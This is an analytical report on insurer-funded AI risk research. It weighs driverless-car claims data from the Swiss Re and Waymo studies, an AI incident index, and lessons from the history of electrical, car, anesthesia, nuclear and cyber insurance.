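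The result was *Insuring Emerging Risks from AI* (2024), a report on American liability law. Weil, Pistillo and colleagues expect that insurers could lose traditional business such as car insurance but gain new business covering AI agents and cyber security. Mike Osborne, an Oxford professor and co-author, argued in the Mind Foundry interview for compulsory insurance for companies that develop risky and powerful models. This might make developers more careful, but it would also guarantee insurers some customers.

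The reinsurance broker Gallagher Re produced the second report, *Smart Systems, Blind Spots*, with MIT and Testudo. In it, Hill and Pocock argue that traditional policies may not fully cover AI-specific failures, a gap that Testudo's own policies are meant to fill.

The third report, published by Trout and colleagues in July 2026, has 37 authors. Four work for AIUC, including the lead author, five for the insurers Generali and QBE, five for brokers, one for Anthropic and one for OpenAI. Nine authors, including all five from the insurers and two from Ben-Gurion University in Israel, list a second affiliation called The Spark. The report doesn't give a budget or research programme for The Spark, so it shows only that these organisations worked together.

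The long list of authors is also weak evidence of agreement. According to a note in the report, some authors only reviewed a section, and only Trout necessarily endorses all of its claims. Szpruch and Gabriel Weil, the lead author of the Oxford report, are both on the list, so these projects are less independent of one another than their number suggests.

An earlier article by Trout, published in 2025, dealt mainly with catastrophic risk from frontier developers. Its funding came from GovAI, an AI policy research organisation, and the Cambridge Boston Alignment Initiative, which supports AI safety research, so it doesn't count as insurer-backed work.

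### What the projects study

The table classifies the eleven projects and papers by main subject.

| Project or paper | Insurance side | Research partners | Date | Main subject |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI2 | AXA | Edinburgh, Warwick, Oxford | From 2025 | Error rates |
| Singh and colleagues | Munich Re | Oxford | 2023 | Error rates |
| Ghandwani and colleagues | Munich Re | University researchers | 2024 | Error rates |
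| Li and colleagues | Munich Re, Hartford Steam Boiler | None | 2025 | Accumulation risk |
| Reißinger and colleagues | Munich Re | Ludwig Maximilian University | 2025 | Copyright |
| Sarna and colleagues | Munich Re | None | 2025 | Copyright |
| Weil and colleagues | Aioi R&D Lab - Oxford | Oxford, Institute for Law & AI | 2024 | Law and insurance |
| Hill and Pocock | Gallagher Re, Testudo | MIT | Undated | Law and insurance |
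| Trout and colleagues | AIUC, Generali, QBE, brokers | Ben-Gurion and others | 2026 | Law and insurance |
| Stanford affiliation | AXA | Stanford | From 2024 | Several |
| MIT programme | Generali | MIT | From 2025 | Insurers' own use of AI |

Three of the eleven are mainly about error rates, and one is about accumulation risk. None is mainly about bias, explanation, or catastrophic and alignment risk, though AI2 includes bias, AXA's interests at Stanford include interpretability, and one of the three parts of Trout and colleagues' report is about catastrophes.

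The count depends heavily on Munich Re, which accounts for five of the entries. Counting its papers as a single programme would leave seven projects, of which AI2 is mainly about error rates and Munich Re's programme is partly about them. A fuller count would also include insurers' unpublished studies and any relevant grants from the AXA Research Fund, which pays for academic work on many kinds of risk. Berger said that Munich Re hired researchers with doctorates in mathematics and statistics directly from universities. Their salaries also pay for research but don't appear in any list of grants.

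The sums are small next to public spending on AI safety. Safeguarded AI, a programme run by Britain's publicly funded Advanced Research and Invention Agency, has a budget of £59 million (University of Oxford, 2025), almost 30 times AI2's total. If AXA and the universities are contributing £1.15 million to AI2, that is about 2% of the Safeguarded AI budget.

Some of the larger budget goes to problems that also matter to insurers. One part of Safeguarded AI pays nine teams to develop mathematical guarantees for AI in areas such as healthcare, infrastructure and manufacturing. One of these teams, at Oxford, is working on guarantees for AI that runs business processes. Insurers could clearly use that work, so public funders also have reasons to favour risks that researchers can quantify.

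### Who sets the questions and owns the data

AXA helped choose AI2's research questions. UKRI says businesses help create and carry out each Prosperity Partnership so that the research meets industry's needs, and it names Marcin Detyniecki of AXA as AI2's business partner. The announcements do not say who will own the data or whether AXA can delay or block a paper.

Those terms could matter a great deal, because an insurer may have claims records that no university can get elsewhere. Suppose AXA let the researchers study its records but not publish them. If they found that a fairness audit predicts lawsuits, AXA could use the result to set prices, but other insurers couldn't check it.

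Munich Re's papers likewise share methods but not customer data. Li and colleagues used public datasets and released their code, and Reißinger and colleagues tested a public model, so other researchers can repeat the experiments. Neither paper uses claims or test results from Munich Re's customers, although von Gablenz says the company applies its research to pricing and to limiting accumulation.

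Some of the researchers have a commercial interest in the results. Berger co-wrote the paper by Singh and colleagues and led the team that sold aiSure. Osborne co-founded Mind Foundry, advises the Aioi lab and co-directs the Oxford initiative, so he had a role in three of the organisations behind the report he co-wrote.

The published findings don't all favour the sponsors. Li and colleagues concluded that correlated errors are widespread, an unwelcome result for a company that insures many models. Reißinger and colleagues reported that their safest prompt made worse pictures. The greater danger is that a sponsor withholds an unwelcome result. If Munich Re found that its test results predicted claims poorly, it could correct its prices without telling anyone, and a competitor relying on the published method would repeat the mistake.

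### What researchers would have done anyway

The list of projects shows what insurers chose to support, but not whether their money changed what researchers study. Suppose the list includes an insurer's £1 million grant to a university team to study error rates. If the team would otherwise have studied alignment, the grant moved it away from that subject. But if the team would have studied error rates anyway with public money, the research council can now give that money to an alignment team, so the insurer's grant could lead to more alignment research.

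Some evidence suggests that insurers joined work already under way. *Algorithmic Insurance*, which proposed a way to estimate a model's liability risk from its predictive performance, appeared in 2021, two years before Munich Re's paper with Oxford. Singh and colleagues started from a method other academics had published and argued that its estimates were less cautious than claimed. Szpruch leads a separate research programme on the responsible use of AI in finance, a subject close to AI2's.

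For the funding scheme's 2027 round, UKRI requires the main academic and business partners to have at least a year's record of joint research. If the same rule applied to AI2's round, AXA and Edinburgh were already working together before they won the grant. But AXA's interest could have prompted that earlier work too, so the rule doesn't show what Edinburgh's researchers would have studied without it.

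A better test would compare teams that narrowly won insurers' grants with teams that narrowly missed them, and follow what both groups published over the next five years. If only the winners moved towards studying error rates, the money probably caused the shift. Such a study would need dozens of comparable grants and a list of the unsuccessful applicants. AI2 is one grant, and the other insurers have not published the proposals they turned down.

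## Claims and incident records from AI systems in use

Insurers give little money to AI research, but their claims records contain information that laboratories cannot produce. For example, a few years of claims records would show how many of the bank refund agent's wrong answers led to claims, which testing could not show.

No insurer appears to have published claims or incident records for chatbots or coding agents. Driverless cars are the best-measured case, because motor insurance is compulsory, claims are common and the mile is the accepted unit of use.

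### The Swiss Re and Waymo studies

Waymo, owned by Google's parent Alphabet, runs driverless taxis in several American cities. *Comparative Safety Performance of Autonomous- and Human Drivers* (Di Lillo, Gode and colleagues, 2023) compared liability claims against Waymo with claims against ordinary motorists. The human baseline came from the reinsurer Swiss Re, whose records for 2016 to 2021 cover more than 600,000 claims and 125 billion miles. This baseline included only cars registered in the parts of San Francisco and Phoenix that Waymo served.

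The table gives claims per million miles, with 95% confidence intervals for Waymo's cars in brackets. The baseline varies slightly because Waymo split its miles between the two cities differently in each mode.

| Who drove Waymo's cars | Miles | Property damage | Human baseline | Bodily injury | Human baseline |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Software alone | 3.9 million | 0.78 (0.16–2.27) | 3.26 | 0 (0–0.95) | 1.11 |
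| Software with a human supervisor | 35.2 million | 0.17 (0.06–0.37) | 3.17 | 0.09 (0.02–0.25) | 1.09 |
| Trained human drivers | 14.4 million | 2.22 (1.52–3.13) | 3.34 | 0.55 (0.24–1.09) | 1.01 |

The driverless cars had three property claims, compared with about 13 expected at the human baseline rate, and no injury claims, compared with about four expected. Di Lillo and colleagues call both differences significant because the confidence intervals don't overlap with the baseline's. The injury result only narrowly meets that test, since the upper end of its interval, 0.95 claims per million miles, is 14% below the human rate.

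Trained drivers in Waymo's cars also had fewer property claims than ordinary motorists (bottom row). Their intervals overlap with those of the driverless cars, so by its own test the study did not show that the software was safer than a trained professional.

A larger study followed in December 2024. According to Waymo's *New Swiss Re study* (2024), the cars had driven 25.3 million driverless miles in four cities, with nine property claims and two injury claims. The expected numbers for human drivers were 78 and 26, so the reductions were 88% and 92%. Applying the earlier study's method to these counts, and treating the expected numbers as exact, gives a range of 78% to 95% for property and 72% to 99% for injury. The reductions were almost as large (86% and 90%) when compared with human drivers of 2018–2021 models with aids such as automatic braking, so newer cars explain little of the advantage.

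The mileage for human drivers is the least reliable figure in these studies. Swiss Re's records show how long each car was insured but not how far it was driven, so the researchers estimated the distance from state averages. *Initial Indications of Safety of Driverless Automated Driving Systems* (2024) criticizes this estimate as possibly inaccurate. An error could matter in the 2023 Swiss Re study, where the injury result would no longer be statistically significant if people had driven about 17% further than estimated. For the same to happen in the 2024 Swiss Re study, they would have to have driven more than three times as far as estimated, which is hard to believe.

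Waymo and Swiss Re both had an interest in the outcome. Each employed three of the 2023 paper's six authors, and the paper names no outside funder. Swiss Re's individual claims records are private, so outsiders can't reproduce the baseline.

### Claims beside crash counts

Waymo's own crash analysis covers far more driving, a total of 271 million miles (Loupia, *Waymo affirme avoir évité 841 blessures en 271 millions de miles*, 2026). In September 2026 the company reported 841 fewer injury crashes than human drivers would have had, a reduction of 82% (Slashdot, *Waymo Says Its Self-Driving Cars Reduced Injury-Causing Accidents by 82%*, 2026). Loupia also reports that the gap was wider for pedestrians and cyclists. These figures imply about 1,026 expected injury crashes and 185 actual ones, or 0.68 actual crashes per million miles.

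The 2024 claims study found only 0.08 injury claims per million miles. This figure and the crash count cover different periods, but most of the gap between them probably comes from fault. A crash count includes crashes in which someone else ran into a Waymo, whereas a liability claim succeeds only if the insurer accepts some responsibility. *Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026) found that Waymo's driverless cars rear-ended other vehicles 91% less often than human drivers did, but were rear-ended only 40% less often. Claims are therefore the better measure of how often a system causes harm.

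Missing reports are also less of a problem in claims data. Around half of American crashes, and a third of those with injuries, are never reported to the police, according to IIHS's *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), but driverless-car companies have had to report even scrapes to the federal regulator. Insurance claims have a more consistent threshold because each one requires somebody to ask for money and an adjuster to decide who was responsible.

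Teoh and colleagues work for or with IIHS, a road safety institute founded by insurers and best known for its crash tests. To make the police and company records comparable, they read each report and asked whether a reasonable person would have called the police. They judged that this might be true of only 22% of the 736 crashes. Of these, 64 involved driverless Waymos, which had covered about 50 million miles by the end of 2024. Their rate of such crashes was 68% lower than that of human drivers. The gap ranged from 76% in Phoenix to 35% in San Francisco, but in Austin, where the sample was small, the Waymo rate was 4% higher.

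The result depends on the researchers' judgment about which crashes to count. If they had counted twice as many of Waymo's driverless crashes, the reduction would have been 36%. But they had no stake in Waymo's success and still found a large advantage.

They could do this for only one company, because operators must report crashes but not mileage. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026) notes that such studies are limited to operators that publish their mileage. Cruise, a rival that has since closed its driverless programme, had 50 crashes that met the same standard, but nobody outside the company can tell whether that was a high number for the distance its cars drove.

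### Faults that leave no claim

In November 2026 California barred Waymo's driverless cars from freeways. Fortune reported that month that several had entered a construction closure and one had tried to get around highway patrol cars holding back traffic. Waymo said no collisions or injuries resulted, and it paused driverless freeway rides nationwide. By the end of the month it had also issued two safety recalls, one still without a fix, according to Carscoops.

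The freeway fault was serious enough for a regulator to act, but it would not appear in a count of crashes or claims. Good results from city streets could not have ruled it out. Teoh and colleagues' figures contain no freeway driving, because Waymo's driverless cars did not use freeways in the years studied. Weather can expose a similar gap. Waymo suspended its service in Atlanta because its cars could not handle flooding, according to a headline in Claims Journal's *Wyamos Are Way Safer Than Human Drivers, IIHS Finds* (2026).

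An insurer can allow for new conditions by giving the old record only partial weight, a method that actuaries call credibility weighting. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) applies it to driverless cars. Suppose an insurer gives Waymo's city record a weight of 25% on freeways and the human baseline 75%. With 0.36 property claims per million miles in the record and 3.08 in the baseline, it would start from:

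0.25 × 0.36 + 0.75 × 3.08 = 2.4

The insurer would then move towards Waymo's own figure as freeway miles built up. The method produces a cautious price, but no one could use it to find out whether the cars misread construction closures.

Very rare harm is missing from claims simply because the systems have not been used enough for it to appear. Teoh and colleagues found no fatal crashes involving Waymo's cars in the federal reports up to the end of 2024. By the rule of three, 50 million miles without a fatal crash is consistent with a rate as high as six per 100 million miles. American roads see a little over one death per 100 million miles, so 50 million miles is too little driving to establish that Waymo's cars killed fewer people.

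A single crash can also matter far more than the average one. Cruise's programme ended after one of its cars dragged a pedestrian whom another vehicle had thrown into its path. The Swiss Re studies compare the number of claims, not their cost, and a comparison of this kind would count the Cruise crash as one injury claim, the same as a sprained wrist.

Claims data also arrives late. Both injury claims in the 2024 study were still open when Waymo announced the results. The delay matters little for a car whose software changes slowly, but an AI agent may be running on a different model by the time a court decides the damages for its mistake. Liability claims also leave out people who have no legal case or never learn what caused the harm, such as applicants rejected by a biased lending model.

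### An incident rate for general AI

No one has a measure of use for chatbots and agents comparable to miles driven for cars. Trout and colleagues tried to build a substitute from public data for 2023 to 2025, using one index of incidents and another of usage.

The incident index averages four series:

- media and volunteer reports in the AI Incident Database that involve generative or frontier AI
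- OpenAI's disclosures of complaints, content removals and reports of child abuse material
- Anthropic's disclosures of banned accounts and reports of child abuse material
- lawsuits about generative or frontier AI

The usage index combines the number of people using Gemini and ChatGPT, daily ChatGPT messages, the amount of text models process, and what businesses spend on access to models. Business spending counts double to balance the consumer figures. Trout and colleagues set each series to 1 in its first year, normally 2023, so they could average quantities as different as lawsuits and messages.

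Incidents grew by about 100% a year, which means they doubled. Usage grew by about 350% a year, which means it multiplied by 4.5. Over two years, the ratio of incidents to usage therefore fell to:

(2 ÷ 4.5)² ≈ 0.20

Dividing the incident index (3.77) by the usage index (19.26) gives 19.6%, so on this measure incidents per unit of use fell by about four fifths.

Trout and colleagues call the validity of the indices "fragile", mainly because the incident index combines different kinds of events. A lawsuit alleges a harm, while a banned account may mean the company prevented one. A company that hires more moderators will also find more violations, even if its model has not changed. The number of lawsuits also depends heavily on the definition used. The lawsuit series contains 173 cases over three years, but Trout and colleagues cite another count of some 800 AI-related suits by American consumers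 in 2025 alone.

Trout and colleagues tested the result by leaving out one or two series at a time, and the ratio fell in 44 of 45 versions. In the exception, the incident index contained only company disclosures, which had almost no data for 2023. The test shows that no single source drives the result, but it can't detect a bias that several sources share. For example, journalists may have stopped covering routine chatbot errors. If the share of incidents that reached the public had halved since 2023, the true ratio would have fallen to about 40% instead of 20%. If the share had dropped to a fifth, there would have been no improvement. Trout and colleagues suspect that underreporting has grown.

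The exercise also included one comparison within a single company, which showed much less improvement. Between 2024 and 2025, OpenAI's moderation figures grew 5.1-fold and ChatGPT messages grew 5.8-fold, so the ratio of moderation figures to messages fell by only about 12%. Better detection may have hidden a larger improvement. But the comparison covers one product and is the closest thing in the exercise to a measure like crashes per mile.

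Even a real fall would not prove that the models had become more reliable, because people may have learned to use them for the tasks they do well. Either change would help an insurer equally, but a researcher would draw different conclusions from each. The analysis also comes from AIUC, whose business depends on AI agents being insurable.

### Fewer failures, larger losses

Trout and colleagues think the worst losses are growing while the rate of incidents falls. They contrast the Air Canada case, which cost the airline C$812, with a lawsuit by Wolf River Electric, a Minnesota solar company that says false statements in Google's AI search results cost it tens of millions of dollars in contracts. They also say that wrongful death suits against AI companies could each settle for millions.

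These are a handful of prominent cases, and some of the sums are allegations or guesses. The largest loss also tends to rise with usage even if the technology stays the same, just as a city's worst crash tends to be more severe when more people drive. But if each customer is using AI much more, the cause of the increase hardly matters to an insurer with a fixed number of policies.

An insurer's expected losses can rise even as an AI system fails less often. Suppose a system once failed 100 times per million uses, at $800 each, for an expected loss of $80,000. It now fails 20 times per million uses, but one failure in 5,000 leads to a $20 million lawsuit. The ordinary failures cost $16,000 and the lawsuits add an average of $80,000, so the expected loss is now $96,000, up 20% despite an 80% drop in failures.

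The insurer might not notice for years. If one failure in 5,000 leads to such a lawsuit, the chance that a file of 1,000 failures contains none is (1 − 1/5,000)¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 82%. Most insurers with a file that size would see only $800 losses and conclude that the business was becoming safer.

### Who holds the records

Larger sets of records would help, but the existing ones are scattered. Developers have detailed logs of their own systems' failures, while public databases cover many systems in little detail. Trout and colleagues want insurers to combine public reports with their policyholders' data in a shared database. Each entry would record the type of system, the model and version, the harm, the estimated loss, any known cause, and evidence such as logs.

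The main obstacle to pooling AI claims data in the United States is that an insurer with better data can price more accurately than its rivals, and would lose that advantage by sharing. Competition law is less of an obstacle because the McCarran-Ferguson Act lets insurers pool claims data. Suppose one insurer has 200 AI claims and ten others have 10 each. The random error in an estimated claim rate is roughly one divided by the square root of the number of claims, so it is about 7% for the large insurer and 32% for each small one. Pooling all 300 claims would reduce the error to about 6% for everyone, which is a large improvement for the small insurers but only about one percentage point for the large one.

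Cyber insurers faced the same choice and were slow to share data. Major companies formed a partnership to do so, CyberAcuView, only in 2021. Trout and colleagues argue that AI insurers give up less by sharing, because the technology changes so fast that private data is soon out of date. That is true, but pooled records would age just as quickly, which also weakens the case for the shared database. Information about causes and safeguards should stay useful longer than failure rates.

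Insurers and their customers may also want to keep an incident secret. Trout and colleagues cite evidence that insurers have sometimes helped policyholders hide information that could have been used in lawsuits. They also doubt that developers will report near misses voluntarily. They want governments to require disclosure of severe incidents, alongside a database of voluntary, anonymous reports that a body such as NIST could run. The EU's AI Act already requires some reports of serious incidents, but much of that information will go only to regulators.

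Their outline of what each entry should contain doesn't include how much the system was used. They would collect usage data separately, from model providers, to set premiums. Unless the two sets of records can be joined, researchers would have the same problem with AI agents that they have with Cruise's 50 crashes.

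## How insurers influenced safety in earlier technologies

Insurers have had to cover new technologies before with few records to rely on. Trout and colleagues argue that insurers helped make electricity, cars, anesthesia and nuclear power safer, and could do the same for AI agents. Whether cyber insurance has improved security is more disputed. How much credit insurers deserve in each case depends partly on what research they supported, what changed afterwards, and what else could have caused the change.

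### Underwriters Laboratories and electrical fires

Property insurers founded Underwriters Laboratories (UL) in 1894 because they were paying for damage from a new cause of fires, electrical equipment. UL wrote safety standards, tested products against them and certified those that passed. No law required certification, but insurers, retailers and wholesale buyers came to expect the UL mark. Insurers also formed the National Fire Protection Association, which drafts the National Electrical Code. The code sometimes requires certification from UL or another approved tester, so the kind of testing that insurers first paid for eventually became part of rules that governments could enforce.

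Trout and colleagues cite the arc-fault circuit interrupter as evidence that UL's standards save lives. The device cuts the power when it detects current jumping across damaged wiring. UL introduced a standard for it in 1996, and the code required it from 1999. Government engineers estimated that it could prevent at least half of electrical fires. American home fires involving electrical failure fell from more than 63,000 in 1996 to about 46,000 in 2019.

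The device probably explains only part of that fall. If it prevents half the fires in homes that have it, about 54% of homes would have needed one by 2019 to explain the whole decline, and it spreads slowly to old houses because the rule covers new wiring. Insurers also deserve only indirect credit, since they no longer fund UL but helped establish it as an organisation that could work on new hazards without their money.

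### Crash tests and rollover injuries

The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), which is funded by insurers, publishes a crash-test rating for each car model, and manufacturers redesign their cars to score better. Better designs make it easier for regulators to raise the legal minimum for safety, and IIHS then makes its own tests harder. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (Trout, 2025) adds that car insurers developed crash tests long before the federal government did and lobbied for compulsory airbags.

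Trout and colleagues report that the risk of serious injury or death in a rollover was 27% lower in cars from model years 2010–2016 than in those from 1995–1999. They credit much of the difference to design changes that IIHS ratings prompted. The figure comes from a 2018 study by Viano and Parenteau, who looked at stronger roofs alongside curtain airbags, side airbags and other improvements. Because it compares old cars with new ones, it reflects the combined effect of all these changes, including any that IIHS ratings did not prompt.

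Engineers have disagreed about whether stronger roofs help. *Occupant Kinematics and Injury Mechanisms During Rollover in a High Strength-to-Weight Ratio* (2010) notes that numerous experiments and crash analyses had failed to show that roof deformation causes injuries. IIHS researchers suspected that earlier analyses had mixed vehicles and drivers that differed in other ways, so they compared only midsize SUVs. In almost 23,000 real rollovers, drivers of SUVs with stronger roofs had a lower risk of serious injury or death, after adjusting for driver age, vehicle stability and U.S. state. Small cars showed a similar pattern. This is good evidence that roof strength matters, although IIHS had an interest in the answer.

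Curtain airbags are another likely cause, and a federal standard covers them. NHTSA, the federal road safety regulator, found that just over a quarter of vehicles in rollovers between 2016 and 2021 had curtain airbags that met the standard. Suppose airbags alone had cut the risk by 15% in the newer cars. All the other changes, including stronger roofs, would then need to have cut it by only 14% to produce the total:

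1 − (0.73 ÷ 0.85) ≈ 14%

The 27% is therefore an upper limit on what IIHS's roof tests achieved, unless some other change made rollovers more dangerous.

### Anesthesia claims

In the 1970s, American anesthesiologists faced rising malpractice premiums. Insurers and the American Society of Anesthesiologists responded with the Closed Claims Project, which began in 1985, according to OpenAnesthesia's *Closed claims*. Anesthesiologists read insurers' files on finished cases and looked for recurring causes of injury. The insurers' most important contribution was the files, which no hospital could have assembled alone because severe injuries were rare.

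For *Role of monitoring devices in prevention of anesthetic mishaps* (1989), reviewers examined 1,175 claims from 17 insurers to judge whether extra monitoring would have prevented the harm. *Adverse respiratory events in anesthesia* (1990) found that breathing problems accounted for 522 of 1,541 claims, and that 85% of these involved death or brain damage. The reviewers thought better monitoring would have prevented 72% of the injuries, but they knew how each case had ended, which can make a mistake look easier to avoid than it was. They also found that three problems, including placing the breathing tube in the esophagus, caused about three quarters of the cases, which gave hospitals a short list to work on. Trout and colleagues report that anesthesiologists who adopted the project's recommended practices received premium reductions of 15–25%.

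Anesthesia deaths fell from about 1 in 10,000 patients in the 1970s to 1 in 100,000 in the 1990s, and Trout and colleagues say that experts widely regard the project and other insurers' efforts as a major cause. This is hard to establish because the Society issued its monitoring standard in 1986, before the project had published either of these studies. European countries then modelled their own standards on it, according to *Tribute to Dr. Takuo Aoyagi, inventor of pulse oximetry*. Pulse oximetry, which measures blood oxygen through a sensor on the finger, contributed to the change.

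The new monitors also do not fully explain the improvement. Death and permanent brain damage made up 56% of claims in the 1970s, 42% in the 1980s and 32% in the 1990s. From 1975 to 2000, the odds that a claim involved one of these injuries fell by about 5% a year, and the pace did not clearly change after the monitors came into use in 1986. Much of the improvement therefore came before either the monitors or the project could have had much effect. *Patient Injuries from Anesthesia Gas Delivery* notes that equipment was also getting better.

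These percentages are shares of claims, not injury rates. Suppose 56 of 100 claims are severe. If the number of severe claims stays at 56 while the others rise from 44 to 119, the severe share falls to 32% without any patient being safer. The Anesthesia Patient Safety Foundation (APSF, 2001) reported that insurers were also making fewer payments, which suggests that the improvement was real.

Clinical trials have not settled how many lives pulse oximeters saved. *Peri-operative pulse oximetry in low-income countries* cites a review of trials in which oximetry reduced episodes of low blood oxygen by 33–67% but had no statistically significant effect on deaths. The trials were far too small to detect such an effect. If 1 patient in 10,000 dies, researchers would need about 470,000 patients in each group for an 80% chance of detecting a halving of the death rate. The Closed Claims Project could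 identify causes of deaths too rare for trials to study, but it couldn't measure how many deaths its advice prevented.

### Nuclear inspections and the operators' mutual

Nuclear power is the main case of insurers working to prevent rare disasters. Utilities were reluctant to build reactors without affordable insurance. After the Price-Anderson Act of 1957 provided government backing, insurers pooled their money to cover harm to the public. Their pool, American Nuclear Insurers (ANI), is owned by investor-owned insurance companies rather than by the plants it insures.

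ANI had almost no claims to base prices on, so it hired nuclear engineers to inspect the plants. Their findings determine an Engineering Rating Factor, which can add a surcharge to a plant's premium. Trout reports that this factor correlates with the findings of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), the federal regulator, and with a safety index that the industry usually keeps private. This suggests that ANI's engineers can identify which plants are safer, but it doesn't show that the surcharges improve safety.

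A surcharge may be too small to matter much. Suppose it adds $200,000 a year to a nuclear plant's premium. A 1,000-megawatt reactor that sells electricity at $40 per megawatt-hour earns that in five hours. Inspections can still help if the insurer's engineers find a fault that the operator has missed, or if the operator fears losing its insurance.

ANI's work did not prevent the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania, where a reactor partly melted. Trout accepts that sceptics "have a point" here, but notes that it is hard to know how many such accidents would have happened without ANI.

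The Three Mile Island accident showed nuclear plant operators that they had large uninsured risks of their own, and that one company's mistake could turn the public and regulators against all of them. They created the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) to raise standards, and a new insurer, Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited (NEIL). NEIL is a mutual, owned by its policyholders, so a careless operator costs the others money.

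The Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) inspects plants, pools incident reports, carries out research and grades each operator. It relies mostly on peer pressure, but it once got a plant owner's chief executive and chief operating officer removed by leaking damaging information to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission. Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited adds a financial incentive, because an operator must belong to INPO to buy a policy and INPO's inspections affect the premium.

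Trout takes the contrast between ANI and NEIL as a sign that mutuals are better than investor-owned insurers at getting an industry to cooperate. The comparison is suggestive, but NEIL also had the advantage of starting after Three Mile Island, when every operator had just seen what an accident could cost. The NRC could revoke a plant's licence, and the threat of stricter regulation gave operators another reason to support INPO. So it is hard to say how much the insurance itself contributed.

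Cooperation could also keep information from the public. The owner of Three Mile Island sued the reactor's manufacturer, and the case began to reveal damaging evidence about both companies. They settled abruptly, under pressure from other plant owners who feared more bad publicity.

### One serious accident in 400 reactor-years

Insurers seem to have judged the risk of a nuclear accident better than the government did. The Rasmussen report, a government-commissioned study from 1975, estimated one serious accident per 20,000 years of reactor operation. A 1981 study inferred a rate of about one per 400 years from insurers' premiums. According to Trout, a 1992 NRC study based on actual events showed that the insurers' figure was more accurate.

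To see how a premium implies a frequency, suppose an insurer charges $250,000 a year for a policy with a $100 million limit. If a serious accident would use up the whole limit, and the premium covers expected claims and nothing else, the implied chance is:

$250,000 ÷ $100 million = 0.25%, or one in 400

But part of any premium covers the insurer's costs and profit. If only a quarter of this premium was for expected claims, the insurer's estimate of the chance of an accident was one in 1,600. If a typical accident would cost less than the policy limit, the insurer's estimate was higher. The figure of one in 400 is calculated from the premium, so it may not match what any underwriter believed.

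American reactors had operated for roughly 500 reactor-years before the Three Mile Island accident. The chance of at least one serious accident in that time was about 71% at the insurers' estimate of one in 400, and about 2.5% at the government's estimate of one in 20,000, so the accident counts heavily against the government's estimate. However, the insurers' estimate is much less impressive if they set the premiums after the accident, because anyone in 1981 could have reached nearly the same answer by counting one accident in 500 reactor-years. Trout and colleagues say that insurers were pricing accurately at least as early as the 1970s, which suggests that they set the premiums before the accident.

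Since then, the United States has had about 100 reactors for most of the past four decades, or some 4,000 reactor-years, without another partial meltdown. A rate of one per 400 reactor-years would have produced about ten. The rule of three puts the upper bound on the rate at about one per 1,300 reactor-years. Either reactors became at least three times safer than the premiums had implied, or the premiums overstated the risk from the start.

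Trout and colleagues prefer the first explanation and give INPO and NEIL much of the credit. They also point out that nuclear insurers now pass less of their risk to reinsurers, which suggests growing confidence. But after inflation, ANI's maximum cover has barely grown since 1957. Insurers have learned to price losses up to their coverage limits, which are much lower than the total cost of a nuclear disaster.

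ANI's engineers also knew what sort of accident they were trying to prevent. Trout finds that insurers handle dangers they have identified fairly well, even when data are scarce, but handle unidentified ones badly. Before September 2001, for example, American insurers typically included terrorism coverage in commercial policies at no extra charge.

### Cyber insurance

Cyber insurers have many more customers than nuclear insurers do, and face attackers who adapt to each new defence. *The Limits of Regulating AI Safety Through Liability and Insurance* (Schwarcz and Wolff, 2025) treats cyber insurers' record as a warning against relying on insurers to make AI safe.

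One criticism of cyber insurers is that they assess customers largely by questionnaire. A company may truthfully answer that it uses multi-factor authentication (a second proof of identity, such as a code sent to a phone) even though some of the accounts with the most access are exempt. Insurers have also had weak data on which precautions prevent losses, so they have struggled to reward the right ones.

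Schwarcz and Wolff argue that the lawyers who manage the response to a breach often restrict what investigators write down and who may read it, because a frank report could help someone sue the policyholder. This protects the policyholder in court, but it limits what the insurer can learn and makes the next breach harder to prevent. The anesthesia project avoided much of this problem by using closed claims, since a report can do less damage once a case is over. But waiting for cases to close caused a delay of several years, which matters more in computer security than in anesthesia.

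A reply by an AIUC employee, published by the Institute for Law & AI, leaves open whether AI insurers will spread good practices or merely shield their customers from liability. The main evidence that cyber insurers have done some good comes from the differences between their loss ratios and from the spread of multi-factor authentication.

A loss ratio is the share of premiums that an insurer pays out in claims. Apart from luck, the best cyber insurers may owe their low loss ratios to choosing customers who were already safe. Suppose 500 companies each have a 1% chance of a breach this year and another 500 each have a 3% chance. If one insurer takes all the safer companies and charges the same premium as its rival, it can expect 5 breaches to the rival's 15 and a loss ratio a third as high, but the total number of expected breaches is still 20. If the rival got its customers to become as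 safe as the others, the total would fall to 10.

To tell whether cyber insurance improves security or more secure companies are the ones that buy it, researchers could follow the same companies before and after they buy insurance. Trout cites a study of American car insurance that did something similar. Drivers who agreed to let an insurer monitor them were already safer than average, and became 30% safer once monitoring began. Cyber insurers would need a result like this to show that they improve security.

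The industry's overall loss ratio is also weaker evidence than it appears. Trout notes that American cyber insurers paid out only 32.4% of premiums in 2017, despite the NotPetya attack, which caused about $3 billion in insured losses. But some of the largest claims, including a $1.4 billion dispute involving the drug company Merck, arose under property policies, so the ratio for cyber policies excludes them.

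Multi-factor authentication is better evidence of influence, because insurers could refuse to cover companies that did not use it. Tech Policy Press' *Why Insurers May Unwittingly Become AI Safety Champions* credits insurers' worries in the 2010s with making it standard. Trout and colleagues suggest that insurers competing for customers were too slow to require it, and that an earlier requirement could have reduced the surge in ransomware that drove up premiums in 2020 and 2021. Technology companies and governments were also promoting multi-factor authentication. Insurers probably sped up the adoption of a known safeguard, which is different from paying for research to discover a new one.

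Low coverage limits weaken insurers' incentive to do more to prevent breaches. Trout and colleagues report that insurance covers only 28% of the cost of an average breach at an insured company. If a $400,000 security project would prevent a $1 million breach, the company should pay for it, but the insurer would save only $280,000, so it has no reason to fund the whole project.

### The conditions behind the successes

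The table compares the five cases on four conditions that might explain why insurers did more in some industries than in others.

| Case | Cooperation among insurers | Shared data | Pace of change | Limits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Electrical safety | One jointly founded laboratory | Common standards and tests | Slow | Varied with the property |
| Car safety | One jointly funded institute | Public ratings | Moderate | Low for most drivers |
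| Anesthesia | Many insurers opened their files | Pooled claims | Moderate | Moderate |
| Nuclear power | One pool and one mutual | Pooled incident reports | Slow | High |
| Cyber security | Mostly competitors | Little until 2021 | Fast | Low |

Insurers cooperated and shared data in all four of the more successful cases. A single pool or a jointly funded institute spreads the cost of research among the insurers that benefit from it.

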